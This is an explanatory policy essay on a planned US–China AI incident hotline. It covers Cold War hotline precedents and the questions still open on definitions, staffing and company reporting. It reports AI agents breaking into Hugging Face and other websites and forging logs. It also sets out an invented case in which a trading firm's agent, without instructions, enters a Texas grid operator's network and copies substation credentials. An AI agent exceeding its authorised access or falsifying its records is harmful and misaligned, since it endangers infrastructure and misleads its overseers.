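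The nearest precedent for an AI incident channel is the use of the Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that they were going only to investigate. The Soviets could see aircraft heading towards the war zone, and Johnson's message meant they did not have to guess why.

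In a 1971 agreement, each government promised to use the line to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about any unidentified objects its warning systems picked up. Because negotiators had named these events in advance, a duty officer did not have to decide whether a call was appropriate.

The American and Chinese armed forces have a weaker record:

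- In 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. It is a forum for discussion and has no emergency procedure.
- In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador waited about twelve hours for a first meeting with a Chinese official, and China held the crew of 24 for eleven days.
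- In 2008 the ministries opened a defence telephone link, and in 2015 they added a procedure for using it in a crisis.
- In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the next maritime meetings over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

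Beijing did not take a crisis call even though a procedure for such calls existed. Chinese officials have long suspected that hotlines make it safer for American forces to patrol near China's coast, and so encourage the patrols. They have also withheld contact in protest. Moscow and Washington were bitter rivals too, but both wanted their hotline open when relations were at their worst.

Beijing's objection applies less well to AI, because making it easier for an American laboratory to report an escaped AI agent harms no Chinese interest. The risk is that Beijing will treat the AI channel as another contact it can suspend during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. The military memorandum that CBS News reported in September could reduce that risk if it required both sides to answer calls as well as maintain a line.

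### What the AI channel still needs

*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported Bessent's remarks to CNBC after the talks in New York. He said the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would then discuss protocols, so that both could agree on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" and hostile groups. Four questions need answers before the line is of much use.

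Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "AI incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. A definition based on damage would miss an AI agent that has entered a power company's systems but not yet switched anything off. A definition that included every break-in involving AI would overwhelm the channel with reports, since hackers now use AI routinely. A workable compromise would be to report any AI system that has acted outside its operator's instructions and has reached, or could soon reach, computers in the other country.

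Neither government will report AI incidents caused by its own intelligence services. If a spy agency's AI hacking agent went out of control, the country responsible would have to either admit to the operation or stay silent, which would be dangerous.

Bessent and He Lifeng run economic policy and are not available around the clock to take calls about AI incidents. The two governments would need permanently staffed duty offices with the authority to reach the military, the cyber agencies and the AI companies. The offices could test the line between them daily, and an unanswered test would be a warning. This is the part of the September promises that each government could verify without inspectors.

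Sputnik reported that Bessent expected either side to warn the other "promptly", but a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the public learned of it in late August. A 2025 California law gives developers of the strongest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Prompt warnings between the two governments would need a rule requiring companies to report incidents quickly.

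To protect secrets, a first message could contain only the time, the systems affected, the sender's response and whom to call. The two governments could agree that sending a notice is not an admission of legal fault and that neither will publish it without the other's consent. The 2014 memorandum has a similar confidentiality rule. But under such a rule, outsiders could not tell whether anyone was using the channel.

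### An invented case

Suppose a trading firm in Hangzhou uses an AI agent to predict American electricity prices. Without being told to, the agent finds a leaked password, enters the network of a grid operator in Texas and copies the credentials used to control substations. Staff in Texas notice at two in the morning, when it is four in the afternoon in Beijing.

Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted its autonomous bots hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. It also describes a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that sought information from a map app. Tencent attributed this activity to evaluations of other companies' models.

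If American officials saw traffic from Chinese servers inside a power company's network, they would remember Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American infrastructure that Washington regards as preparation for war. A deliberate attack would be a sensible first guess. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

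Under the September wording, officials would first have to decide whether this was an incident, since the power had stayed on. If they decided that it was, the victim's side would make the first call. Beijing would probably know nothing about the intrusion, because only the firm could have noticed its agent's behaviour, and the firm may not have checked. Within the hour, Beijing could honestly say at most that it had not ordered the intrusion and was looking for whoever ran the software.

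A government that had ordered the attack would send the same reply, so the reply alone should not change anybody's mind. Stopping the agent would be stronger evidence. Suppose American officials start at even odds between accident and attack. Suppose they also think Beijing could shut down a runaway agent within two hours in nine cases out of ten, while an attacker would give up such valuable access that quickly in only three out of ten. If the intrusion stops within two hours, the probability of an attack falls from 50 percent to 25. The grid operator can see that the intrusion has stopped without relying on Beijing's word.

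Logs would help less because agents can forge them, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. Beijing might therefore pass on a false record in good faith. Texas would have to share addresses and times without revealing which other weaknesses its engineers had found.

Whether the channel survived would depend on what happened after a notice. Washington might want to prosecute the firm or put it on the Entity List. If American prosecutors used Beijing's own notice as evidence, Beijing would disclose less next time. But if nobody faced any consequences, companies would have little reason to restrain their AI agents. One answer is to let victims and prosecutors act on what they find independently, but not on the notice.

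### Can a promise matter if nobody can check it?

Sceptics consider the human control pledges worthless because either army could ignore them undetected. One reply is that most officers do not set out to cheat, and that a leader's promise can change the manuals they follow, the courses they take and the specifications for the equipment they buy without any foreign inspector.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is evidence for both sides. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty helped make that choice permanent. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

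The Pentagon's experience gives some evidence of how well soft rules work inside one military. In 2021 it issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which officials understood to be important but not binding. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

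So the memo had some effect, though an uneven one, even with an office supporting it and an auditor reviewing it. The Lima and Shenzhen promises have no such office or auditor. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's June memorandum also keeps accountability for AI within the chain of command and away from outside regulators.

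Domestic law is easier to observe than training, but a law passed after a summit is not necessarily a result of it. Congress passed its statement on nuclear weapons and AI a month after the Lima meeting, but the United States had made its commitment in 2022. Members of both parties had sought the ban in the Senate draft since 2023. The Lima sentence may have helped these measures along but did not start them.

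A change that follows a promise and requires a government to give something up would be better evidence. Some such changes would be visible because American law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and give reasons. Congress must also be told of every waiver, and it receives a yearly report on autonomous weapons until 2029. If the new directive required a person's approval for "major military actions" and cited Shenzhen, the promise would have shaped doctrine. If it loosened the review without mentioning human involvement, the pledge would look like merely a televised remark. If the Pentagon delayed a programme because it could not keep a person in control, that would be stronger evidence than either.

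On the Chinese side, outsiders could look for a published military regulation, new wording in the textbooks of the army's academies, or reports of exercises in which officers earn credit for rejecting a machine's advice. Beijing could also narrow its definition of acceptable autonomous weapons at the UN. Repeating that AI must stay "under human control" would not be new evidence, because Xi was already using the phrase before Shenzhen.
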